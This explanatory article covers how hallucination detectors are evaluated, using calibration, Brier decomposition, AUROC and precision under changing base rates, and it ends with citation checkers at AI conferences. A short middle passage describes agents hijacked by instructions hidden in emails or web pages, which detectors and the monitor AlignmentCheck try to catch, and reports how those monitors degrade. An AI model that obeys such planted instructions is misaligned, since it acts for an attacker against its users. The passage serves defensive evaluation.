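A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the group's score. For a perfectly calibrated detector, every point lies on the diagonal. The constructed detector has points at (0.1, 0.06), (0.5, 0.39) and (0.9, 0.80), all below the diagonal, so hallucinations are less common in each group than its score implies. The detector's average score is 0.26, although only 20% of the answers are hallucinations.

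In this diagram, Murphy's reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by group size. His resolution term is the same average, but with distances measured to a horizontal line at the base rate.

| Score | Observed frequency | Distance from diagonal | Share of reliability term | Distance from base rate | Share of resolution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
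| 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.0011 | −0.14 | 0.0137 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.0024 | +0.19 | 0.0072 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.0010 | +0.60 | 0.0360 |

The answers that scored 0.9 are a tenth of the total but provide 63% of the resolution. Brier similarly observed in 1950 that the most useful forecasts are generally those in the extreme classes. He also published an early table of this kind, covering 85 forecasts of rain. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but even in the top class (80% or more) it fell only about half the time.

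The shape of the curve shows what kind of correction a detector needs. When all the points lie below the diagonal, as here, the scores are too high throughout. An overconfident detector gives scores that are too extreme at both ends, so its points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Liu and colleagues found that most of their judges were overconfident in their verdicts, although the companies that sell decision models present the probabilities as a measure of certainty.

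Points can also miss the diagonal by chance, but that is an unlikely explanation here. If the constructed detector's scores were exact probabilities, about 95% of samples of this size would give observed frequencies between 8% and 12% for the first group, 43% and 57% for the second, and 84% and 96% for the third. The actual figures of 6%, 39% and 80% all fall outside these ranges. Chance alone would also give a reliability term of only about 0.0004 on average, a tenth of the actual one.

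The terms are much less certain when there are few forecasts. Siegert's example uses 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one. Sorting them into five groups and replacing each forecast with its group's observed frequency lowers the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.116, so the reliability term is about 0.022. Fitting a smooth curve instead lowers the score only to 0.128, for a reliability term of 0.010. Some of the groups held only four forecasts, so part of the 0.022 probably reflects chance.

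The constructed detector uses only three scores, so Murphy's three terms add up exactly to its Brier score. Most detectors can output any value between 0 and 1, so researchers have to sort the scores into bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the sum is then no longer exact.

### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows what happens to the constructed detector under five separate changes.

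| Version | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0045 | 0.0569 | 0.1076 | 0.33 | 0.832 |
| Perfectly recalibrated | 0 | 0.0569 | 0.1031 | 0.36 | 0.832 |
| Every score squared | 0.0057 | 0.0569 | 0.1087 | 0.32 | 0.832 |
| Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 swapped | 0.5453 | 0.0569 | 0.6484 | −3.05 | 0.168 |
| Always 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle group split, then recalibrated | 0 | 0.0738 | 0.0862 | 0.46 | 0.850 |

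Perfect recalibration replaces the scores with 0.06, 0.39 and 0.80. The reliability term falls to zero and skill rises from 0.33 to 0.36. The gain is small because miscalibration accounted for only 4% of the Brier score. The rest remains because the detector puts hallucinations and correct answers in the same groups, and changing a group's score can't separate them. The gain is also a best case, since the new scores are tested on the same answers used to calculate them.

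Recalibration improves the score of a badly calibrated forecaster far more. If we treat Finley's tornado forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, their Brier skill score is −0.90 relative to always forecasting the base rate of 1.8%. Replacing those probabilities with the frequencies that Köppen found, 28% and 0.9%, raises the skill score to +0.14 without any change in Finley's judgement of the weather maps.

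Squaring every score turns 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The AUROC stays the same, but someone who reads 0.01 as a probability would expect one hallucination in 100 answers and would find six. The top group becomes better calibrated, at 0.81 against an observed 0.80, while the other two become worse, so the Brier score rises only from 0.1076 to 0.1087. The logarithmic score rises more, from 0.359 to 0.393, because the 42 hallucinations in the lowest group now each add a penalty of 4.61 instead of 2.30.

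Swapping the top and bottom scores leaves resolution unchanged because the groups stay the same. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution does not depend on direction, so a detector that is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. AUROC does depend on direction, and it falls to 0.168. Recalibration could repair this detector only if it could reverse the order of the scores, which isotonic regression, for example, cannot do.

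A detector that always gives 0.2 has perfect reliability and no resolution. It is better calibrated than the original detector, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.16 against 0.1076. *ConfidenceBench* is therefore misleading when it describes lower Brier scores as better calibration, because the score also depends on resolution.

Only the last change adds resolution. Suppose a second check, such as a search for supporting documents, splits the 200 answers in the middle group into 100 with 68 hallucinations and 100 with 10. Setting the score of each of the four groups to its observed frequency then gives a skill of 0.46. The improvement comes from new information about the answers, which no formula applied to the old scores could supply. A formula can lose information, though. One that gave the same score to the groups at 0.5 and 0.9 would lower the resolution from 0.0569 to 0.0457.

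### Published detectors under the same decomposition

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) applies Murphy's decomposition to a test set with almost the same base rate. The two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model, answered 10,705 questions and got 19% wrong. The detectors estimated the chance that each answer was right rather than wrong, which doesn't change the Brier score, its three terms or the AUROC as long as the labels are reversed too. The last column gives the Brier score after Platt scaling.

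| Detector | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Token probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Decision model (Laya) | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| The same Gemma model as judge | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
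| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | n/a |

The probe's raw Brier score is no better than that of always predicting the base rate, even though the probe ranks answers best, because its reliability term nearly cancels out its resolution. The probe was underconfident, partly because Alves and Vermeersch had trained it with weights that made correct answers count for less. Platt scaling cut its reliability term from 0.07 to 0.0001 and gave it the best Brier score, without changing its AUROC. The model's stated confidence in its answers was already well calibrated, so recalibration could improve it very little.

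Suppose a company wants to use answers without review as long as 95% of them are right. It could accept 62% of the answers with the probe, 15% with token probabilities, and 0.2% with the decision model, even though the decision model was much better calibrated than either before rescaling. These results come from one small model and almost entirely from one reading-comprehension dataset. They are also a weak test of judges, because the judge was that same small model. On six other datasets the probe still ranked answers best, but the company could accept only 21% of the answers at the same standard.

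*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a similar pattern with small Qwen models. On 842 questions, stated confidence had the best reliability term (0.002) but the worst Brier score (0.171). Agreement between sampled answers had the best Brier score (0.147) despite the worst reliability term (0.008), because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. Against a base rate of 28% correct answers, the Brier scores give skill scores of 0.15 for stated confidence, 0.25 for a probe and 0.28 for agreement.

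In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which tests reasoning models, stated confidence was overconfident, while a probe was well calibrated, with a reliability term close to zero. Probes had higher resolution than stated confidence in all three studies, but were better calibrated in only some of them. Calibration depends heavily on the detector's training or the prompt's wording, and is easier to correct afterwards than resolution.

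Reliability and resolution can also change independently in people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. One group practised with an AI system that displayed cautious probabilities. When they later worked without it, their average reliability term had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose by only 0.010, not clearly more than in the groups that had seen other displays. They had mainly learned to be less certain and were little better at recognising cancerous cells.

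To raise resolution, developers need a signal that adds new information. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 language models to rate each completed task on several scales besides confidence, including the effort it had taken and their own ability. For each model, they picked the scale that best predicted failure. On average, its AUROC was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than that of confidence, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Picking the best of seven scales after seeing the results inflates these figures, but effort and ability were the best predictors for most of the models.

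## The same detector when hallucinations become rare: why AUROC does not move

In the constructed detector's test set, a fifth of the answers were hallucinations. Suppose a company now runs the detector on a more reliable system, where only 2% of answers are hallucinations, about the share of tornadoes among Finley's cases. The AUROC stays at 0.832, but only 25% of the answers that score 0.9 are now hallucinations, down from 80%.

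### Why AUROC ignores the base rate

AUROC compares one randomly drawn hallucination with one randomly drawn correct answer, so it makes no difference how many there are of either. All that matters is how often each score occurs within the two classes:

| Score | Share of hallucinations | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 82.25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 15.25% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 2.5% |

Counting ties as half, a hallucination at 0.9 wins 98.75% of its comparisons with correct answers, one at 0.5 wins 89.875% and one at 0.1 wins 41.125%. Averaging over the hallucinations gives

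AUROC = 0.40 × 0.98750 + 0.39 × 0.89875 + 0.21 × 0.41125 = 0.832

The base rate does not appear in this formula. Raising the number of correct answers from 800 to 9,800 multiplies both the number of pairs and the number of wins by 12.25.

The whole ROC curve stays where it is for the same reason. The detection rate is a share of the hallucinations and the false-positive rate is a share of the correct answers, so neither depends on the mix. Precision does, because flags come from both classes. With *H* for the detection rate, *F* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate,

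precision = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

If the company flags only answers that score 0.9, *H* is 0.40 and *F* is 0.025. Precision is then 80% when the base rate is 20%, but only 25% when the base rate is 2%.

### The case for AUROC

Many researchers choose AUROC because of this invariance. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compares detectors across languages in which a model makes mistakes at different rates. A detector's percentage correct would partly reflect the quality of the model, so the study uses AUROC, citing its robustness to unequal classes and lack of a threshold. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) makes a similar choice for five models that answer questions about endoscopy images, with hallucination rates from 44% to 77%.

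AUROC is also the main measure in OpenHalDet, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues with tasks ranging from trivia to writing code. Developers comparing detectors often don't know the eventual base rate, or how harmful a miss will be compared with a false alarm. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that developers in this position have no reason to prioritise fixing one ranking mistake over another. AUROC suits that situation because swapping any two neighbouring answers ranked in the wrong order raises it by the same amount.

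The invariance also means researchers can label fewer answers. A random sample of 1,000 answers at a base rate of 2% contains only about 20 hallucinations. In 95% of such samples, the constructed detector's measured AUROC would fall between about 0.73 and 0.93. With 200 hallucinations and 800 correct answers, the range narrows to between 0.80 and 0.86. Researchers can therefore raise the share of hallucinations in a test set and get a much steadier estimate of the same AUROC. Results from Li and colleagues show the effect of sample size. They give a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.85 for perplexity on 1,964 trivia answers from a small Llama model, but 0.30 to 0.77 on 33 coding answers.

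These are good reasons to compare detectors by AUROC, but it doesn't show what happens when someone acts on the scores. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that AUROC measures the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of a score, not the version users get. Li and colleagues similarly caution that their benchmark does not certify a detector for high-stakes use without further validation, calibration and human review.

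### The constructed detector at a base rate of 2%

To see what AUROC leaves out, keep the 200 hallucinations and add correct answers until there are 10,000 answers in all. The added answers have the same mix of scores as the original 800. The counts, rounded to whole answers, are:

| Score | Hallucinations | Correct answers | Observed frequency | Frequency at the old base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
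| 0.1 | 42 | 8,060 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 78 | 1,495 | 5% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 245 | 25% | 80% |

The Brier score falls from 0.108 to 0.071, which looks like an improvement. In fact the detector treats each kind of answer exactly as before. Its average squared error is 0.2716 on hallucinations and 0.0666 on correct answers, and the Brier score is the average of the two, weighted by the base rate:

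Brier = *b* × 0.2716 + (1 − *b*) × 0.0666

As hallucinations become rarer, the detector's score falls because the correct answers, on which its errors are smaller, count for more. But the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate falls much faster, from 0.16 to 0.0196. The detector's skill therefore drops from +0.33 to −2.6.

| | 20% hallucinations | 2% hallucinations | 2%, after correction |
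|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Reliability | 0.0045 | 0.0531 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0569 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Brier score | 0.1076 | 0.0707 | 0.0176 |
| Skill | 0.33 | −2.61 | 0.10 |

In Murphy's decomposition, the uncertainty term shrank to about an eighth of its old value. The reliability term grew almost twelvefold because the detector still assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to groups in which only 25% and 5% of the answers are hallucinations. More than half of the reliability term comes from the middle group, which is large and has a hallucination rate far below the detector's estimate. By the formula above, the detector's raw scores do better than always forecasting the base rate only when between about 10% and 70% of the answers are hallucinations.

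### Correcting the probabilities for a new base rate

If the company knows the new base rate, it can repair the probabilities without collecting new labels. The repair is easiest to follow in odds, the number of hallucinations for each correct answer. Among answers with a given score,

odds of hallucination = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (share of hallucinations with that score) / (share of correct answers with that score)

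The first factor is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the score. The rest is the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how scores are spread within each class. For a score of 0.9 it is 0.40/0.025, or 16. If the likelihood ratio stays the same when the base rate changes, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Here the prior odds fall from 1/4 to 1/49, so every group's odds must be 4/49 of what they were.

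| Score | Old frequency | Old odds | New odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.639 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.246 |

These match the frequencies in the larger set of answers, so the reliability term falls to zero. Flores and colleagues use the same rule for medical tests and note that it works only if the original scores are meaningful as probabilities. The constructed detector's raw scores were too high even at the old base rate. Applying the rule to the raw score of 0.9 instead of the corrected 0.80 gives 0.42 rather than 0.25, and the overall skill is then only 0.04.

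Full correction raises skill only to 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the recalibrated detector at the old base rate. The detector can no longer identify any group of answers that are mostly hallucinations, and it gives 60% of hallucinations a score below 0.9, as it does thousands of correct answers. The recalibrated detector's skill falls less under the logarithmic score, from 0.32 to 0.23, because that score gives more credit for separating a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

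Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how high a flag's likelihood ratio must be when the event is rare. The paper is about predicting violence by defendants awaiting trial, but the same arithmetic applies to hallucinations. For at least half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio must be at least 49. The constructed detector's ratio of 16 meets that standard only when at least one answer in 17 is a hallucination. Recalibration can't help because it changes the threshold's value but not which answers score above it.

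Flags that are usually wrong can still be useful, as Köppen found with Finley's warnings. A reviewer who checks the 325 answers at 0.9 will find 80 of the 200 hallucinations after reading 3% of the output. A reviewer who picked answers at random would have to check about 4,000 to find as many.

### When more than the proportions change

The prior correction assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of the two classes change but the distribution of scores within each class does not. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable for many diseases, whose signs are much the same where the disease is common and where it is rare. It may be less reasonable for hallucinations. If a developer cuts the base rate from 20% to 2% by improving the model, the remaining errors may be the ones the detector is most likely to miss.

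The mix of correct answers can change too, even if the base rate stays at 2%. Suppose that a quarter of the correct answers in the original test were about obscure subjects, and that these included all 20 correct answers with a score of 0.9. One in ten correct answers on an obscure subject then scores 0.9. If obscure subjects make up 5% of the 9,800 correct answers in use, 49 correct answers score 0.9, and 62% of the flags at that score are right. If they make up half, 490 correct answers score 0.9, and only 14% of the flags are right.

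Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured an effect of this kind in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their detectors are designed to detect hijacked AI agents rather than hallucinations. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads. The detector uses the record of the agent's actions in a session to score how likely it is that the agent has obeyed the attacker.

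One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent used and how the session went, had an AUROC of 0.879. They fixed its threshold in advance, at a level that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of sessions without attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, those figures give a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught.

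The precision of 0.076 depends heavily on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The test set's result falls between these because 27% of its harmless sessions were hard negatives.

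A larger change can also destroy the ranking. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of sessions and tested them on another, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection. AUROC does not depend on how many cases belong to each class, but it can change when the cases themselves are different.

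A company can test part of the label-shift assumption without labelling anything. If only the proportions have changed, the share of answers that score 0.9 must equal 0.40*b* + 0.025(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate of hallucinations. Suppose that share is 3.25%. The base rate should then be 2%, and 15.7% of all answers should score 0.5. If 25% of all answers score 0.5 instead, something besides the base rate has changed. Passing this check is only weak evidence that nothing else has changed. If correct answers had become slightly harder to recognize, so that 3.25% of them scored 0.9 instead of 2.5%, the share scoring 0.9 could be the same with no hallucinations at all. Labels from actual use are more trustworthy. Checking a random 100 of the answers that score 0.9 would measure the percentage that are hallucinations to within about 8 percentage points.

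### Whether precision-recall area is a remedy

Because precision responds to the base rate, many researchers recommend replacing the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve when one class is rare. It plots precision against the detection rate at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises the result. One common way to compute the area multiplies each gain in the detection rate by the precision at that threshold. For the constructed detector at the old base rate, this gives

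0.40 × 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.527 + 0.21 × 0.20 = 0.57

At a base rate of 2%, the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.14. Unlike AUROC, this area changes with the base rate, but it is hard to interpret alone because a detector that guesses at random has an area equal to the base rate. The detector's area was about 3 times the old base rate and is about 7 times the new one.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* reports results for a detection method called RadFlag on models that hallucinated at different rates. On a model that hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, RadFlag had a precision-recall area of 73%, which is lower than guessing would achieve. Its AUROC was 37%, so it tended to rank hallucinations below correct answers. On another model, which hallucinated in 44.1% of its answers, the AUROC rose to 45% while the precision-recall area fell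 to 39%. Comparing only the areas would suggest that RadFlag did much worse on the second model, although its ranking was better there.

McDermott and colleagues dispute that rarity is a reason to prefer precision-recall area to AUROC. They prove that both measures can be written in terms of the false-positive rates found by using each hallucination's score as the threshold. AUROC is one minus the average of those rates. Precision-recall area divides each rate by the share of all outputs that score above the threshold before averaging. That share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count for more.

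Whether precision-recall area is a suitable measure depends on how people will use the detector. It gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, which suits a publisher that can check only the 50 most suspicious answers. A hospital that must not miss a wrong dose cares about the hallucinations with low scores, and precision-recall area gives those too little weight, however rare they are.

The extra weight can also favour one group of cases over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept whichever most improved the chosen measure. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by precision-recall area improved it in the group with the higher base rate and made it worse in the other. Their tests on real data gave mixed results where the groups' base rates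 were similar and clearer support where they differed more. Developers who tune a hallucination detector by precision-recall area could therefore improve it on subjects where the model often errs and neglect those where it rarely does.

Abbasi and colleagues account for the test mix by computing the area for a stated attack rate. They keep all the test cases and reweight them with the precision formula. An earlier version of their study discarded attacks until only 2% remained, which made the uncertainty interval about two and a half times as wide. Reweighting makes results from different test mixes easier to compare, provided the scores within each class stay the same.

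Even the precision-recall area at a low attack rate can rank the worse alarm higher. Their results include AlignmentCheck, a language model that judges each of the agent's actions, and a simpler detector based on features such as session length. AlignmentCheck had the higher AUROC, 0.856 against 0.830, but the smaller precision-recall area at a 2% attack rate, 0.089 against 0.152. At the thresholds fixed in advance, both caught nearly 80% of attacks, and AlignmentCheck had the higher precision, 0.083 against 0.054. The simpler detector did better at higher thresholds, where it would catch fewer attacks. Someone who already has a threshold in mind learns more from the precision and detection rate at that threshold than from either area.

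Precision-recall area shares one limitation with AUROC. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the prior correction doesn't change it. The constructed detector has the same precision-recall area before the correction, when its skill is −2.6, as after it, when its skill is 0.10.

### How common hallucinations are in use

Test sets often contain a much higher share of hallucinations than everyday output does. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses HaluEval, a popular test set, and notes that it is balanced between hallucinated and correct answers, while real-world distributions are skewed. Two of the detectors in that study each classified 93.1% of the test cases correctly. If such a detector had the same error rate on hallucinations and correct answers, and 2% of answers were hallucinations, only 22% of the answers it flagged would be hallucinations.

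In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test set of conversations about Korean finance. It too is half hallucinated, because they made a faulty counterpart for each sound conversation, mostly by editing the answers. One detector, the small open model Qwen3-8B, had a precision of 85% on it and caught 53% of the hallucinations. If its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 59% at a base rate of 20% and 10% at a base rate of 2%. The real figures could differ, since natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than edited ones.

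Published hallucination rates vary widely. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) found that AI coding assistants hallucinated in 58.3% of their answers on average, though it asked each only 15 questions. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested agents that explore databases and report what they find. Most of the models had a rate of zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 included information that its data did not support in 4.08% of its findings, and GLM-4.6 did so in 1.65%.

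Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, fall in between. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi, in an analysis for The New York Times, judged 91% of the answers correct after Google upgraded the system to Gemini 3, up from 85% before. Google says the study has "serious holes". According to the Miami Herald, the 4,326 searches came from the SimpleQA benchmark, so the 9% error rate may not apply to typical searches.

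In its 2025 results for GPT-5, OpenAI reported how often responses to prompts from ChatGPT traffic contained at least one major factual error. With web browsing, the rate was 4.8% for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering, 11.6% for the faster version and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may have different rates.

The hallucination rate also depends on whether the unit counted is a claim or a whole response. OpenAI noted when it announced GPT-5.2 that error rates are far lower for single claims than for whole responses, because most responses contain many claims. Aigazine reports errors in 0.8% of that model's claims and 5.8% of its responses. A detector that checks each claim separately can show a reader exactly where the error is, but it has to find much rarer events.

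The last column below shows how these differences would affect the constructed detector if it flagged every output with a score of 0.9 and kept its likelihood ratio of 16 on every task. Holding the ratio constant isolates the effect of the base rate, though a real detector is unlikely to be so consistent across such different tasks.

| Outputs | Hallucination rate | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|
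| Coding assistants' answers | 58.3% | 96% |
| A balanced test set | 50% | 94% |
| Google AI Overviews on SimpleQA | 9% | 61% |
| GPT-5 responses, with reasoning | 4.8% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's database findings | 4.08% | 40% |
| GLM-4.6's database findings | 1.65% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2's single claims | 0.8% | 11% |

The base rates are uncertain. For its GPT-5.2 measurements, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find errors, and that model can make mistakes. Aigazine reports a rate of 7.3% for responses from GPT-5 with reasoning in those later tests, compared with 4.8% in OpenAI's original results. For the constructed detector, that difference would raise precision from 45% to 56%. A company deciding how many reviewers to hire would do better to calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates than to rely on one published figure.

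## Citation checkers at conferences: false alarms and the cost of review

Language models that help with a bibliography sometimes invent papers with plausible titles and authors. AI conferences now screen submissions for such references automatically. Their citation checkers are hallucination detectors whose flags take a lot of work to review, because a person has to look at each one before anyone rejects a paper.

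Fabricated references in conference papers became a public issue through audits by GPTZero, a company that sells detection software. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 confirmed fabricated references in 53 (1.1%) of the scanned papers. At least three reviewers had read each of these 53 papers. GPTZero had already reported 50 confirmed cases after scanning 300 of about 20,000 submissions to another conference, ICLR 2026.

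ICLR then ran its own checker, which extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. In its retrospective on the review process, ICLR (2026) says that the system had "a significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. For example, the checker would flag a real paper with a non-English title if the submission's authors had translated the title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, checked the flags first, and the program chairs then checked them all, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed fabrications and let their authors appeal. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for rule violations of all kinds.

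The computational linguistics conference ACL 2026 screened papers it had already accepted. An automated system flagged suspicious references, and human experts reviewed all of them. ACL says more than 100 papers cited literature that does not exist. It withdrew their acceptance and later decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process.

Vendors' accuracy figures are little help in planning this work. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports GPTZero's claim that its tool is more than 99% accurate. If fewer than 1% of references are fabricated, a tool that never flags anything is also more than 99% accurate. Finley could likewise have raised his percentage correct by never forecasting a tornado. Shmatko and colleagues say the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed references and has a higher rate of false positives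 because it flags anything it can't find online. They don't say how much higher, so a conference can't work out how many flags its reviewers would have to check.

### A benchmark for citation checkers

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured both kinds of error on 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are real, nearly all from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The rest each contain one of 14 types of fault. Some are easy to check, such as a DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) that leads nowhere, or authors called John Doe and Jane Smith. Harder ones include an entirely invented but realistic paper, or a real title with a word changed, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Need". They made most of the faulty references by altering real ones, and took 108 from published papers.

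The ranking covers thirteen tools. One only looks up DOIs, and the other twelve are general-purpose language models that judged each reference from memory, without access to a database. The table gives results for six tools on 1,119 references, 54% of which contain errors. Precision on this test set is calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at a 2% base rate |
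|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 86% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 87% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 2.6% |

Precision falls at the lower base rate because most of the flagged references are then real. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reviewer would find about one fabrication in every six flags, and with GPT-5.1 about one in 25. The tools' ranking by precision is the same at every base rate because it depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate, but Claude Opus has better precision because it catches four times as many errors.

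Kim and colleagues call a base rate of 2% realistic for a conference, but note that published audits give only a rough estimate. For accepted papers, 2% looks too high. If we assume an average of 50 references per paper, the papers GPTZero scanned contained about 242,000 references, and the 100 confirmed fabrications are 0.04% of them. GPTZero says it found hundreds, but even 500 would be only 0.2%. At a base rate of 0.04%, about one in 260 of Gemini's flags would be right. Submissions may contain more fabrications than accepted papers do, but 2% would mean an average of one per paper.

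The number of references per paper also matters because conferences reject whole papers. Suppose a paper has 50 real references and the checker's errors are independent. Gemini would then flag at least one reference in 92% of such papers, and Claude Sonnet in more than 99.9%. To leave 90% of these papers without a flag, a checker would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. With 50 real references in each of ICLR's 19,525 submissions, a rate of 5% would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms. In practice, the checker's errors probably cluster in certain papers, such as those that cite a lot of obscure work. Fewer papers would then have a flag, but the total number of false alarms would be the same.

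### Why real references look fabricated

Letting a model search databases can increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference, its detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet's false-positive rate more than tripled. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though no database covers everything.

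To isolate the cause, Kim and colleagues removed the language model and applied fixed rules to title searches in three databases:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if at least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Requiring all three to agree cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of 15, but it misses three quarters of the errors because many of the faulty references have a real or nearly real title. Catching those requires a second test, which looks for contradictions between the reference and the record the database returns. Kim and colleagues' tool, bibtex-updater, combines the two tests and has a detection rate of 82.0% and a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

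When the tool passes only the references it can't settle to Claude Sonnet, with database access, the detection rate rises to 99.0% and the false-positive rate falls to 3.7%. At a 2% base rate, that gives a precision of 35%, more than twice Gemini's. On a second test set the false-positive rate was 5.8%, which lowers the precision to 26%. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound and leave them out of the ranking, because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark's list of error types.

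Technical failures can also cause false alarms. During the tests, the Semantic Scholar database rejected the researchers' access key on every request. A checker that treats a failed request as "no record found" would flag real papers whenever a database is unavailable.

### The cost-loss model

Precision measures how much of a reviewer's work is wasted, but it doesn't count the fabrications that a tool fails to flag. Gemini has the best precision of the thirteen tools but misses more than half of the errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a missed fabrication matters compared with the time spent on a review.

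Meteorologists have studied the same trade-off since the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out their standard model, in which a user can pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if it arrives. A road authority, for example, can grit the roads or risk ice. If the probability of ice is *q*, gritting costs *C* whatever happens, and not gritting costs *qL* on average. The authority should therefore grit when

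*q* > *C*/*L*

Studies that Richardson cites put this cost-loss ratio at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.02 to 0.05 for fruit growers and 0.03 for drying raisins. A 5% chance is enough reason to act at a ratio of 0.03, but not at 0.125.

For a conference, *C* is the cost of having people check one reference and *L* is the harm done by a missed fabrication. If a miss is as bad as 20 wasted reviews, the conference should review every reference whose chance of being fabricated exceeds 5%. This rule works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, and many citation checkers give probabilities that are not. The open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B gave a median confidence of 0.95 both when they were right and when they were wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that for seven of eight models, changing the threshold for a flag made almost no difference to performance, because the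 models used only a few confidence values. A conference that wants fewer false alarms or fewer misses therefore usually has to switch tools or change the prompt.

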